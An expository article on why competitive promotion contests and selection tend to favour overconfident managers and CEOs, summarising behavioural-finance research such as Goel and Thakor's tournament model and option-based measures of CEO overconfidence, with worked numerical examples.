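# Why competitive selection and fundraising tend to promote overconfident leaders

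## What overconfidence is and how selection can favor it

Overconfidence is a higher opinion of one's ability, rank or knowledge than the evidence supports. Psychologists have studied it since at least the early 1960s, often by asking people quiz questions. Since the 2000s economists have also looked for it in the people who run companies, and have found a good deal of it. This is puzzling, because competition between managers and between firms should weed out people who make expensive mistakes, as overconfident managers do.

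Economists long assumed that top managers would be largely free of systematic errors in judgment. *Behavioral Corporate Finance* (Guenzel and Malmendier, 2020) traces this assumption to the beliefs that firms select able people, that managers learn from experience, and that boards and markets discipline those who do badly. The selection is severe. About 0.002% of the American labor force heads a publicly listed company, and in one sample of more than 5,000 chief executive officers (CEOs), the average CEO had worked for 21 years at four other firms before getting the job. Yet managers still make systematic errors. Economists who fitted a model to 118 pharmaceutical research projects estimated that the managers expected an average output worth $77.5 million a year, compared with a true average of $24.4 million.

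Guenzel and Malmendier argue that all the safeguards against CEO overconfidence are weaker than they look. CEOs make few acquisitions in a career and can seldom tell how much of the result they caused, so they learn little from experience. Directors have their own biases. Selection may even promote overconfident people, because a contest that rewards results can favor them.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

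*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation means thinking one's ability, performance or chance of success is higher than it is. A driver who believes she can always park perfectly, but manages it three times in ten, overestimates her parking. Overplacement means thinking one ranks higher relative to others than one does, like a driver who thinks he is better than 90% of drivers but is better than only 10%. Overprecision means being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. A driver who is certain that a trip will take 30 to 35 minutes, when traffic can make it take anywhere from 25 to 50, is overprecise. Researchers usually test for overprecision by asking people to give a range that they are 90% sure contains some quantity, such as the length of the Nile. In many such studies, the ranges contain the answer less than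 half the time.

A person can make one of these errors without the others. Moore and Healy gave 82 participants 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each and paid them for accurate guesses about their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the hard quizzes, participants overestimated their scores, guessing 1.50 on average when they had scored 0.71, but they thought the other person had done better. After allowing for real differences in score, they placed themselves 1.36 points too low relative to the other person. On the easy quizzes, where the average score was 8.86, both errors changed direction. Participants guessed that they had scored 8.64 and placed themselves 0.48 points too high.

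Moore and Healy explain the reversal without any appeal to vanity. Someone arrives at a quiz expecting a certain score, *m*, and leaves with a gut feeling, *y*, about how it went. The feeling is unreliable, so a sensible estimate lies between the two:

estimated own score = α*m* + (1 − α)*y*

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger when the feeling is less reliable. People know even less about how others did, so their estimates of other people's scores stay closer to *m*. Suppose everyone expects to score 5, but the quiz is so hard that everyone scores 1. If the old expectation has a weight of 0.2 in judging oneself and 0.6 in judging others, each person will on average guess 1.8 for herself and 3.4 for everyone else. She overestimates her score but wrongly places herself below the others. If everyone had scored 9, she would have guessed 8.2 for herself and 6.6 for the others, which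 is underestimation together with overplacement.

The theory does not explain overprecision, which appeared on quizzes of every difficulty. Participants were about 90% confident in ranges that contained the true score only 73% of the time.

Running a company is probably more like a hard quiz than an easy one. If so, executives may overrate their chances of success without overrating themselves against their rivals, so evidence of one error is not evidence of the other. Collins notes in *Overconfidence* that the finding that most people think they drive better than average does not show that overconfidence led an executive into a disastrous merger. Some decisions may also depend on two errors at once. Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Overconfidence is universal?* that a person who ranks himself high and feels sure of it is likely to start a business, while someone who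 ranks himself just as high but feels unsure, a "wantrepreneur", may risk less.

### Other reasons for a bold decision

Boldness alone does not reveal overconfidence. Imagine four managers who each launch a product that, in ordinary hands, has a 30% chance of success.

- Anna believes the chance is 60%. She has no good reason to, and she is overconfident.
- Ben puts the chance at 30%, correctly, and goes ahead because the prospect of a loss troubles him less than it troubles most people. He has low risk aversion, which is the preference for a safer outcome over a riskier one with the same average payoff.
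- Carla also says 60%, but she has an exceptional record with such products and the figure is right for her. Her confidence is justified.
- David believes 30% and tells the board 60%, because he wants its approval. His confidence is a display.

The board sees four identical launches. Over many launches, though, Carla would succeed twice as often as the others, and better information would change Anna's mind but not Ben's or David's.

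Researchers have often mistaken one of these cases for another. Young people take more risks than older people, for example, and have a reputation for overconfidence, but Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, point out that they may simply be more tolerant of risk. Justified confidence can also be mistaken for overconfidence. Muthukrishna and colleagues discuss the claim that 93% of drivers rate themselves above average, and note that many of those drivers may be right. If nine drivers in ten never have an accident and the tenth has several, most of them could be right, because nine in ten are safer than the average. Researchers can avoid these mistakes by comparing each person's estimate with that person's performance. When Li, Hale and Moore (2025) did this in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, they found that men rated themselves higher against other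 participants than women did on three tasks. But the men had scored better on two of those tasks. They overplaced themselves more than women only on the third, which was guessing people's weights from photographs.

Display is the hardest form of overconfidence to detect from outside, because the person has a reason to hide the real belief. Experimenters can pay people to be honest, but a board of directors interviewing a candidate has no comparable tool. Muthukrishna and colleagues gave students ten coins to spread over ten bands of rank, from the bottom tenth of test-takers to the top tenth, and let them keep only the coins in the band where they actually finished. A student who put coins in the top band merely to look good would lose money.

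### Selection and learning

A selection effect is a difference between the people chosen and the pool they came from that results from how they were chosen, even if no one changes. Suppose a company has 100 managers, of whom 20 are overconfident and 80 are realistic. The overconfident managers pick riskier projects, and a quarter of them have a spectacular success, while the rest do badly. The realistic managers pick safer projects, and one in twenty has a spectacular success. If the company fills its senior posts with the five overconfident and four realistic managers who had these successes, more than half of its new leaders will be overconfident, compared with a fifth of the pool, even though it looked only at results. Goel and Thakor (2008) built a formal model of promotion on this idea. Guenzel and Malmendier note that any trait that leads people to take more risk would have the same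 effect, so the contest would just as readily promote managers who take risks for reasons other than overconfidence.

Success can also make people overconfident. *Learning to be Overconfident* (Gervais and Odean, 2001) models traders who take too much credit for their early successes and so become overconfident. Their overconfidence tends to grow early in their careers and shrink later, as experience gives them a better idea of their ability.

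Both processes would leave a company with overconfident people at the top, so a researcher who first measures confidence after the promotion cannot tell the two processes apart. For selection to produce overconfident leaders, the overconfidence that helped someone win must also last into the new job, and researchers disagree about how far it does. Li and colleagues tested 381 American baseball fans on predicting games, solving visual puzzles and guessing weights. How much a person overestimated on one task barely predicted how much they overestimated on another, with correlations averaging 0.12 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For overplacement they averaged 0.10. Overprecision was much more consistent across tasks, at 0.68, although in a later experiment different ways of measuring a person's certainty gave barely related results.

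Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, reached the opposite conclusion. Using methods from research on personality traits, they found a "core overconfidence" that is common to all three kinds and stable over long periods. The two results are closer than they sound. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on single questions, which are less reliable than longer scales and so make a real trait look weaker. Tymula (2025), in *Heritability of different measures of overconfidence*, studied 1,120 twins and also found results consistent with a modest trait. Heritability was about 19% for overestimation and 17% for overplacement, with most of the variation due to each person's own circumstances. So some people probably are more overconfident than others in a lasting way, but a manager who overrates her products may still be realistic about an acquisition.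 Leaders selected for overconfidence in one job would then carry only part of it into the next.

Overconfident people could come to be in charge by at least five routes, and each calls for different evidence:

- Winning promotion. Firms would have to promote overconfident managers more often than equally able colleagues, and those managers would have to be overconfident before the promotion.
- Impressing those who choose. Directors, voters or colleagues would have to mistake confidence for ability, and to go on doing so when they can also see how the person performs.
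- Choosing to found a company. People who overrate their chances would have to start companies more often than people with the same skills, money and appetite for risk.
- Surviving as a type. Most new businesses fail, so something would have to keep overconfident founders from dying out. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that the few businesses that succeed may give a whole society an advantage over its competitors, even if the typical founder loses.
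- Raising money. Investors would have to favor founders who overrate their ventures over founders with equally good ventures and more accurate beliefs.

### How researchers measure overconfidence in executives

Few CEOs will take eighteen trivia quizzes, but some have taken personality tests. Guenzel and Malmendier report that in one such survey, CEOs were substantially more optimistic than the general public. But optimism is overconfidence only if outcomes fall short of it, and a personality test doesn't measure outcomes. Many economists therefore study what CEOs do with their own money.

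The best-known method of identifying overconfident CEOs comes from *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2005). It uses stock options, which let their holder buy shares in the company at a fixed price, typically within ten years. CEOs receive many options as pay but cannot sell them or bet against their own company's shares, and their careers already depend on how the company does. A risk-averse CEO should therefore use the options once the share price has risen far enough and invest the profit elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate treated habitually waiting too long as a sign of overconfidence. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Executive Hubris Distorts Investment Decisions*, Malmendier explained that such CEOs think "under their glorious leadership the stock prices will keep going up".

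The sample covered 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994, and the number of CEOs classed as overconfident depended heavily on the test. Under the first test, CEOs were overconfident if, at least twice, they had left options unused through the fifth year although the share price was more than 67% above the fixed price. Of the 113 CEOs who had the opportunity to do this, 58 did. Under the second, CEOs were overconfident if they had kept an option into its last year, as 85 of 661 had. Under the third, they were overconfident if they habitually bought more of their own company's shares, as 97 of 158 did.

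All of these tests treat a choice as evidence of a belief, but the choice could have other causes. A CEO might keep options because of private good news about the company, but Malmendier and Tate found that CEOs who held their options past the 67% mark did better than the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, only 46% of the time. Procrastination is also unlikely, since more than two-thirds of those who kept options into the last year had made other trades in their personal portfolios in the two years before. Low risk aversion is harder to rule out. Malmendier and Tate argue that a CEO who minds risk less should also be more willing to borrow, so the company's investment should depend less on how much cash it has. Among their late exercisers, however, investment depended more on cash. This argument is weaker than the direct check on returns because it relies on a theory of how such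 people finance investment.

The option tests also capture only overestimation. An overprecise CEO expects the share price to move less than it will, which makes an option less attractive to keep. Goel and Thakor's model concerns managers who underestimate the riskiness of their projects, so late exercise is an awkward test of it. Malmendier and Tate also observed people who were already CEOs, so we can't tell from late exercise whether the board chose an overconfident person or the job made that person overconfident.

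## How promotion contests favor overconfident managers

Companies often fill a senior post by comparing the people one level down and promoting whoever has the best results. Economists call this a promotion tournament. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) introduced the standard model, which compares prizes for rank with pay for output. In the model, if workers are indifferent to risk, the two allocate effort equally efficiently. Some workers who dislike risk prefer the prizes.

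In a simple version of the model, two equally able managers compete, and each one's result is the sum of effort, *a*, and luck. The winner's prize is worth Δ*u* more than the loser's. Each manager works harder until a further unit of effort costs as much as it is expected to bring in:

*c*′(*a*) = *g*(0) × Δ*u*

Here *c*′(*a*) is the cost of the last unit of effort, and *g*(0) is how much that unit raises the chance of winning when the two contestants are level. *g*(0) gets smaller as luck plays a larger part. If luck follows a normal distribution, doubling its spread halves *g*(0), and the firm would have to double the gap between the prizes to get the same effort.

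In this version, neither manager controls how much luck affects the result. Real managers often do, because they can choose between a safe project and a gamble. *Less Risk, More Effort* (Jacober and Santos-Pinto, 2025) credits Bronars (1986) with the first analysis of tournaments in which competitors choose how much risk to take. Bronars found that a competitor who is behind tends to gamble to catch up, while the leader plays safe.

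### Goel and Thakor's model

In *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, Goel and Thakor (2008) model a contest in which several managers compete to become CEO, and some of them underestimate the risk of their projects. The board promotes one manager, who then decides on the company's investments. Goel and Thakor show that an overconfident manager is more likely to be promoted than a rational one, even though she will sometimes make investments that destroy value.

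Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024) point out in *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests* that Goel and Thakor define overconfidence as underestimating risk, which is overprecision. People often summarize Goel and Thakor's result by saying that the winners overestimate their ability, which is a different error.

The steps are easiest to follow in a simplified version, with different notation from Goel and Thakor's. At the start nobody knows how able each manager is. Everyone knows only the average ability, *m*, and its variance, *τ*². (Variance is a measure of spread, the square of the standard deviation.) Each manager runs a project, with the result

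*y* = *A* + *σε*

where *A* is her ability, *σ* is the amount of risk she chooses, and *ε* is luck, which averages zero and has a variance of 1.

Managers want to stand out but dislike risk, so each stops at a level of risk that feels tolerable. Call that level *s*. A realistic manager chooses *σ* = *s*. An overconfident manager perceives only a fraction *k* of the true variance, so she goes further before the risk feels the same:

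*σ* = *s* / √*k*

If an overconfident manager perceives a quarter of the true variance, she picks a project with twice the spread she would choose if she judged the variance correctly, and she does not think of it as a gamble.

The board sees each result but not the risk behind it. It knows that part of any good result is luck, so it moves its estimate of the manager's ability only some of the way from the average toward the result:

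estimated ability = *m* + *w*(*y* − *m*), where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*₀²)

Here *σ*₀ is the risk that the board assumes everyone took. Since *w* is the same for all managers, the one with the best result also gets the highest estimate, and the board promotes her. This is sensible given what the board knows, but it mistakenly treats a result from a volatile project as if it came from an ordinary one.

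Extra risk produces more very bad results as well as more very good ones, but a contest with one winner rewards only the very good ones. Suppose realistic and overconfident managers have the same average result, but the standard deviation is 1 for realistic managers and 1.5 for overconfident ones. An overconfident manager is then four times as likely to finish more than 2 points above the average, and 17 times as likely to finish more than 3 points above it. Winning usually takes a higher result in a large pool than in a small one, so the overconfident manager's advantage grows with the number of candidates. An overconfident manager has no advantage against a single rival, because each wins half the time.

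### A numerical promotion contest

An invented example, not from Goel and Thakor's paper, shows roughly how large the effect can be. Each manager chooses between a safe project that always yields 1 and a risky project that yields 4 with a probability of 0.3 and otherwise yields nothing. One manager in five chooses the risky project. The company promotes the manager with the best result and breaks ties at random.

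If *j* managers take the risk, at least one of them succeeds, and so a risk-taker wins, with probability

1 − 0.7^*j*

| Managers in the pool | Risk-takers | Risk-takers' share of the pool | Chance that a risk-taker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 51% |
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 97% |

In the pool of 10, each risk-taker has about a 26% chance of promotion and each cautious manager about 6%. In the pool of 50, a cautious manager wins only if all ten gambles fail. But in a contest between one manager of each kind, the risk-taker wins only 30% of the time, so caution is the better way to beat a single rival.

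The risky project is good for the company in this example, since it yields 1.2 on average against 1 for the safe one. If it paid 3 instead of 4 when it succeeded, it would yield only 0.9 on average, and the company would lose on average when a manager chose it. The odds of promotion would stay the same, because any payoff above 1, even 1.1, beats the safe project. A company that promotes on rank alone can therefore fill its top post with people whose projects cost it money.

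### Why a board may want an overconfident CEO

Goel and Thakor show that a board that cares only about the value of the firm may knowingly promote an overconfident manager. Shareholders who own pieces of many companies lose little if one project fails, so they want the CEO to accept every project that makes money on average. But the CEO's own wealth and career depend on a single company, so if she is risk-averse, she will turn down some of these projects. Overconfidence can correct this by making them look safer to her.

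A second invented example shows why the correction works only up to a point. The average project on offer loses money, and the CEO receives a forecast of each project's profit. Because forecasts are unreliable, a careful CEO adjusts each one toward the average loss. She then deducts *r*/2 for each unit of variance that remains, where *r* measures her risk aversion. It follows that she invests when the forecast is higher than

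*k* × *u* × (*d*/*v* + *r*/2)

In this formula, *d* is the average project's loss, *v* is the variance of the projects' true profits, and *u* is the variance of the forecast errors. *k* is the variance the CEO believes the errors have, divided by their actual variance. It is 1 for a realistic CEO, below 1 for an overconfident one and above 1 for a diffident one. Shareholders in this example have no risk aversion and would invest whenever the forecast was above *u* × *d*/*v*.

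Let *d* = 2, *v* = 4, *u* = 4 and *r* = 1, with money in millions of dollars. Shareholders then want to invest in any project with a forecast above $2 million, and the CEO's own cutoff is 4*k*.

| CEO | *k* | Cutoff | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very diffident | 2 | $8 million | Rejects good projects with forecasts of $2 million to $8 million |
| Realistic | 1 | $4 million | Rejects good projects with forecasts of $2 million to $4 million |
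| Moderately overconfident | 0.5 | $2 million | Chooses as shareholders would |
| Very overconfident | 0.25 | $1 million | Accepts bad projects with forecasts of $1 million to $2 million |

A project with a forecast of $1.5 million loses $250,000 on average. The very overconfident CEO accepts it because she adjusts the forecast too little and deducts too little for risk.

Goel and Thakor note that lower risk aversion would have a different effect from overconfidence. In the example, if the realistic CEO cared less and less about risk, her cutoff would fall from $4 million toward $2 million, but no lower. Lower risk aversion can correct too much caution, but it never makes her accept a project that loses money on average, as overconfidence can.

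The contest therefore serves the board's interests only in part. Shareholders in the example are best served by a *k* of 0.5, but a manager with a *k* of 0.1 takes more risk and is more likely to produce the most spectacular result in a large pool. A company that promotes on results alone may therefore choose managers who are more overconfident than it wants. In Goel and Thakor's model, the board fires CEOs who are excessively overconfident or excessively diffident, a prediction researchers can check against dismissal records. But the CEO has already begun to invest by then, so dismissal limits the damage without preventing it.

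Goel and Thakor also predict that overconfident CEOs will spend too little on gathering information. In the example, the realistic CEO believes the variance in a project's profit is still 2 after she has seen the forecast. The very overconfident CEO believes it is only 0.8, so she sees less value in paying for a further market study. The moderately overconfident CEO, who believes it is 1.33, makes the investments shareholders want but also undervalues the study. The prediction makes most sense for evidence gathered after the first forecast. Before she has seen any forecast, an overconfident CEO might pay too much for one, because she expects it to reduce her uncertainty more than it can.

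The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American rules on financial reporting. Goel and Thakor also predicted that it would give investors more precise information but reduce investment in projects.

### What the advantage depends on

The promotion example assumed that all the managers were equally able. Suppose instead that the risk-takers are worse at their jobs and succeed only 20% of the time. One of them still wins 36% of contests in a pool of 10 and 89% in a pool of 50, so a considerably less able manager can still win in a large pool by taking risks. But a single cautious manager who could reliably produce a 5 would beat every risk-taker every time. Differences in ability may also affect effort. In data from professional darts, *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) found that the results for weaker players fit the conventional view that an unequal contest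 discourages effort and lowers performance.

The example also treated the risky projects as independent. If all the risk-takers bet on the same technology or the same housing market, they succeed or fail together, and one of them gets the promotion 30% of the time, however large the pool. That is much less than 97%, though still more than their 20% share of the pool. The company also always promotes a risk-taker after a boom and never after a bust.

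The number of posts matters as much as the number of candidates. With one post for 10 managers, a risk-taker is about four times as likely to win as a cautious manager. With three posts, both kinds of manager have a 30% chance. With five posts, a risk-taker still has a 30% chance, because she wins a post only if her project succeeds, but each cautious manager has a 55% chance. Overconfident risk-takers should therefore do best near the top of a company, where there are many candidates for each post, and worse in junior promotions, which most candidates get.

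A board that could see the risks would judge the results differently. In the simplified version of Goel and Thakor's model, let the variance of ability be 1, and let the variance of luck be 1 for a cautious manager and 3 for a risk-taker. The correct weight on the cautious manager's result is then 1/2, and on the risk-taker's only 1/4. If the risk-taker finishes 4 points above the average and the cautious manager 3 points above, a board that applies a weight of 1/2 to both will promote the risk-taker. A board that knows the risks will credit her with 1 point of extra ability and the cautious manager with 1.5, and will promote the cautious manager. More generally, the variance of the correct estimates is

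*τ*⁴ / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

which falls as a manager takes more risk. Taking risks then makes it harder to earn an exceptional reputation, and the advantage of the overconfident turns into a disadvantage. Real boards probably fall somewhere in between. They can recognize a bold acquisition, but they may find it hard to tell how close a successful one came to failing.

Realistic managers can also gain by gambling. In the pool of 10, a cautious manager who switched to the risky project would raise her chance of promotion from 6% to 22%. If everyone switched, each would win 10% of the time, and the winner would be no more likely than anyone else to be overconfident. Something like this happens in a model by Hvide (2002). Jacober and Santos-Pinto explain that when rational competitors can choose both their risk and their effort, they may all end up taking the maximum risk and making little effort.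 A contest selects overconfident people only if realistic ones have a reason to hold back, such as risk aversion or the prospect of losing their jobs after a failure. In a company that forgives failure, ambition alone may lead people to gamble.

### How overconfidence changes effort

Managers can also win promotion by working harder, and here overestimation matters more than overprecision. A manager who overestimates her ability expects more from each hour of work, so she has a reason to work more. But she may also think she is far enough ahead to work less.

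Santos-Pinto and Sekeris put both effects into Lazear and Rosen's tournament. In their version, a manager's result is her ability, *θ*, multiplied by her effort, plus luck. She believes her ability is *λθ*, so *λ* is greater than 1 if she is overconfident. She chooses the effort *a*₁ for which

*λθ* × *g*(*λθa*₁ − *θa*₂) × Δ*u* = *c*′(*a*₁)

where *a*₂ is the effort of an equally able rival and *g* is the probability density of the difference in their luck. The first *λ* raises effort, because she thinks her work is more productive. The *λ* inside the brackets can lower it, because *g* shrinks as she imagines herself further ahead.

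The outcome of a promotion contest depends on how overconfident the manager is. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris found that, for any given level of the rival's confidence, she works harder than he does and wins more than half the time only if her own confidence falls between two thresholds. Against a rival who is not too overconfident, she benefits from being moderately more confident than he is. If she is more confident still, she makes less effort than he does and usually loses, and at extreme levels her effort approaches zero. An able manager who is far too confident can lose most of the time even to a less able one.

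Most promotions involve more than two candidates, and Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, show that the number makes a large difference. In the simplest Tullock contest, a person's chance of winning is her share of everyone's total effort. An overconfident person thinks that her effort counts *λ* times as much as it does, so she believes her chance is

*λa* / (*λa* + the total effort of her rivals)

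In a contest among *n* equally able people, where *n* is at least 3, overconfident contestants work harder than realistic rivals as long as *λ* is below (*n* − 1)². This limit is 4 with three people and 81 with ten.

An overconfident person with a *λ* of 4, whose rivals are all realistic, would win about 43% of the time against one rival, when a fair share would be 50%. Against two rivals she would win a third of the time, which is exactly her fair share, and against nine she would win about 26% of the time, when a fair share would be 10%. With one rival, she puts her own chance at about 75%, so she expects to win easily and makes less effort. With nine, she puts it at about 59%, so the contest looks closer to her and extra work seems more worthwhile. Overconfidence therefore helps most in a large pool, whether it works through effort or through risk.

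A large pool of overconfident people may also drive realistic people away, because the overconfident work so hard that competing with them can stop being worth the effort. In the simplest contest, five overconfident people with a *λ* of 2 are enough to keep every realistic person out, so the winner is certain to be overconfident. The effect disappears at very high levels of overconfidence, because the overconfident then put in less effort and realistic people find the contest worth entering again.

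The results so far assume that overconfident people are as able as everyone else. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris also consider less able people who wrongly believe they are as able as the best. These people work harder than they would if they knew their true ability, but less hard than their abler rivals. The extra effort reduces their disadvantage, but effort alone never makes them as likely to win as those rivals.

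These results also depend on what the person misjudges. In a model by Ludwig and colleagues (2011), as Santos-Pinto and Sekeris describe it, the overconfident person underestimates how hard the work will be for her. She therefore always works harder than an equally able rival and is more likely to win. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris argue that this assumption is less realistic, because managers and entrepreneurs usually understand how much work a goal requires but misjudge their chance of reaching it.

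Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2023), in *Overconfidence and Gender Equality in the Labor Market*, also found that overconfident workers work harder to win promotion, in a model where employers treat a promotion as a signal of ability. In the model from *Overconfidence and gender gaps in career outcomes* (2024), this extra effort also makes overconfident workers more productive, because they learn by doing, so some of those who win promotion have come to deserve it. But the extra effort is a burden on them, and they discourage their colleagues.

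A manager who chooses both her effort and her risk may react to overconfidence in the opposite way from Goel and Thakor's managers. Jacober and Santos-Pinto study two equally able people who both overestimate their own ability. Each chooses a level of risk, sees the other's choice, and then decides how hard to work. Someone who thinks she is the better of the two wants luck to matter as little as possible. If she believes she is 1 point ahead and the difference in luck has a standard deviation of 2, she puts her chance of winning at 69%. If the standard deviation is 1, she puts it at 84%.

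Taking less risk has a drawback for an overconfident manager who thinks she is ahead, because both competitors then work harder and neither gains on the other. If she thinks her lead is small, she takes the high risk to save effort, as a rational competitor would. If she thinks it is large, she takes the low risk. Jacober and Santos-Pinto find that overconfident managers who take the low risk may also work harder than rational competitors would, unless their overconfidence is extreme. A company may therefore get safer projects and more effort from managers who overestimate their ability, and riskier projects from managers who underestimate uncertainty. Evidence that top managers overestimate themselves does not show that they won promotion by taking large risks.

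Promotion to the top usually takes several rounds, and winning one round can change what people believe about themselves. Chen and Santos-Pinto (2025) modeled two rounds in which overconfidence stays fixed. The overconfident competitor always works less than a rational rival in the final. He may work more in the first round if he is moderately confident and the final prize is much larger than the prize for reaching the final. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2026), in *Success, Learning, and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests*, let overconfidence change between rounds. Four people compete in two semifinals and a final. Three are long-serving employees whose ability everyone knows. The fourth is a newcomer whose ability is either high or low, and nobody, including him, knows which. The probability that it is high is *π*, but he believes it is *π* + *b*, where *b* is his overconfidence.

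If he wins the semifinal, he and his next opponent both revise their beliefs correctly from their different starting points. Suppose a high-ability newcomer would win two semifinals in three and a low-ability newcomer one in three. A win then doubles the odds that he has high ability. If the true probability of high ability was 10% and he believed it was 30%, a win raises the true probability to 18% and his estimate to 46%, so his overconfidence grows from 20 percentage points to 28. If the true probability was 70% and he believed it was 90%, they rise to 82% and 95%, and his overconfidence shrinks to about 12 points. An early win therefore increases overconfidence in people who were unlikely to have high ability and reduces it in people who probably had it.

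Overconfidence can also help the newcomer win the whole contest. A realistic newcomer with poor prospects makes less effort in the semifinal than his opponent because he expects little from reaching the final, but a sufficiently overconfident one makes more. Winning by hard work is weaker evidence of ability than winning easily, so his true chance in the final falls a little, but the gain in the semifinal outweighs this. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove the result for the case where the product of his high and low ability equals the square of his rivals' ability, and their simulations suggest that it holds well beyond that case. In the final, he works harder than his rival only if the product is lower than that square. If it is higher, he works less hard because he overestimates the chance that he far outclasses her.

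## Whether companies do promote overconfident managers

If companies choose their leaders as Goel and Thakor's model describes, overconfident managers should be more likely than other candidates to become CEO, and boards should later dismiss CEOs who turn out to be far too confident or far too timid. The second prediction is easier to check, because public companies announce when a CEO leaves but seldom say whom else the board considered.

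### Which CEOs boards dismiss

Campbell, Gallmeyer and colleagues (2011), in *CEO optimism and forced turnover*, present a model in which, as in Goel and Thakor's, a moderately optimistic CEO serves shareholders best. Boards that act for shareholders should therefore dismiss the least and most optimistic CEOs more often than those in the middle. Campbell and colleagues found strong evidence that boards do this in a large sample of CEO departures.

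Like Malmendier and Tate, Li and Tong judged CEOs' optimism from their stock options in *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*. Their sample contained 3,352 CEOs from 1992 to 2006. They classed a CEO as highly optimistic if she kept options when the shares were worth at least twice the price she would have to pay for them, and as low in optimism if she exercised options when the shares were no more than 30% above that price. About 34% of the CEOs fell into the first group and 9% into the second.

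Li and Tong applied the same cutoffs to 4,596 CEOs from 1992 to 2010. They called the high group overconfident, the low group diffident and everyone else rational. Their figures imply that boards dismissed roughly 9% of the overconfident CEOs, compared with 7% of the rational ones. The rate for diffident CEOs was about 10%, but the sample had so few of them that their higher rate could be due to chance.

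Researchers disagree about which boards are more likely to fire overconfident CEOs. Li and Tong note that Campbell and colleagues found this pattern only in well-governed companies, whereas Choi and colleagues (2013), who also used data from outside the United States, found it whatever the quality of governance. It is also hard to tell who was fired. Li and Tong counted a departure as forced if the CEO left before 59, had not died and did not stay on the board. This rule counts a CEO who left for a better job as fired, and misses a 62-year-old whose board pushed him out. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, estimate that between 38% and 55% of CEO departures would not have happened if the company had done well, which is considerably more than researchers usually class as forced.

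Boards could produce this pattern without noticing anyone's overconfidence. Among the dismissed CEOs in Li and Tong's sample, the overconfident ones had lower share returns in their last year than the rational ones. Among those who retired, the overconfident ones had higher returns. CEOs who take more risk have more very bad years, so a board that simply fires CEOs after bad years will fire more of the overconfident ones.

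### Comparing new CEOs with the other candidates

Dismissals involve only people who are already CEOs. Studying promotion requires comparing the managers who became CEO with those who might have been chosen instead. Li and Tong did this for 1,063 CEO changes, using the option records of each company's best-paid senior managers. The table shows the share of each group that they classed as overconfident.

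| Why the overconfident CEO left | Senior managers in the company | Successors from inside | Successors from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired | 49.5% | 60.3% | 45.8% |
| Dismissed | 43.4% | 39.8% | 18.4% |

Li and Tong found that when an overconfident CEO retired, overconfident insiders got the job more often than their share of the candidates would suggest. After a dismissal, this advantage disappeared, and boards that hired from outside mostly chose rational successors. Li and Tong think CEOs surround themselves with like-minded managers, and that a satisfied board accepts one of them while a dissatisfied board looks for a change. The published version of their study, *Who shall succeed?* (2022), reports the same contrast between retirements and dismissals.

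The measure itself may explain some of this. All the managers in a company hold options on the same shares, so when the price doubles, many of them will have valuable options they have not yet used, and the test will class them as overconfident. A team may therefore seem like-minded just because the company's shares have done well. Li and Tong also kept tracking the winners after their promotion, which gave the winners more time to hold valuable options twice, as the test requires. This problem is less serious, because the results were similar when Li and Tong used only the years before the promotion.

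*Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection* (Banerjee, Dai and colleagues, 2014) dealt with the share-price problem by comparing managers of the same company at the same time. It covered 3,188 changes of CEO at large American companies between 1994 and 2011. In 1,906 of these, the new CEO had been with the company for at least a year, and there were about four internal candidates for each post. Banerjee and colleagues scored each candidate by taking the average profit available on the options she could have used but had not, and dividing it by the share price. If the shares cost $50, a manager with unused options to buy at $30 scores 0.4, and a colleague with unused options to buy at $45 scores 0.1.

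A candidate with an average score had about a 25% chance of becoming CEO, while one who scored a standard deviation higher had almost a 30% chance, after allowing for differences in pay, shareholding, age and position. The relationship also held among the three best-paid managers in each company, and among those who had been there for at least four years. Theory doesn't predict a much larger effect in a pool this small. A lone risk-taker among four managers in the previous section's invented contest would also win 30% of the time, though the match is a coincidence. At very high levels, more confidence may have reduced the chance of promotion, possibly because boards can recognize extreme cases or because people who are far too sure of winning stop working hard.

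The score depends partly on when a manager received her options. A manager who received them years ago, when the shares were cheap, will score higher than a colleague with newer options, even if neither is overconfident. Restricting the sample to long-serving managers only partly solves this problem.

### Why boards choose them

A board might promote an overconfident manager because the company needs someone bolder, or because inattentive directors mistake her luck for skill. Banerjee and colleagues found signs of both. Confident candidates were more likely to be appointed in slow-growing, low-risk companies, and large, low-risk companies gained in value after appointing confident CEOs. But confident candidates also did better where directors sat on many other boards, where directors were well protected against being replaced, and where the company had often bought other companies. A later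 version of the study, *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs*, gives more weight to inattention. If inattentive boards were making expensive mistakes, their companies should have lost value after these appointments, but the 2014 version found no significant loss.

Directors may also favor people who resemble themselves. Beavers and Mobbs (2020), in *Director overconfidence*, found that boards were more likely to appoint an overconfident CEO if at least one independent director was an overconfident CEO elsewhere. Other boards seem to learn from experience. Campbell (2014), in *CEO optimism and the board's choice of successor*, found that reputable or more independent boards were especially likely to replace one moderately optimistic CEO with another.

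### When success is a sign of poor judgment

The more spectacular a success is, the easier it is to mistake luck for skill. Denrell and Fang (2010) show in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that someone who correctly predicts a rare event may be a worse forecaster than someone who missed it. The evidence available beforehand seldom makes a rare event likely, so people who weigh all of it seldom predict one. Those who overreact to a single clue predict rare events often and are sometimes right.

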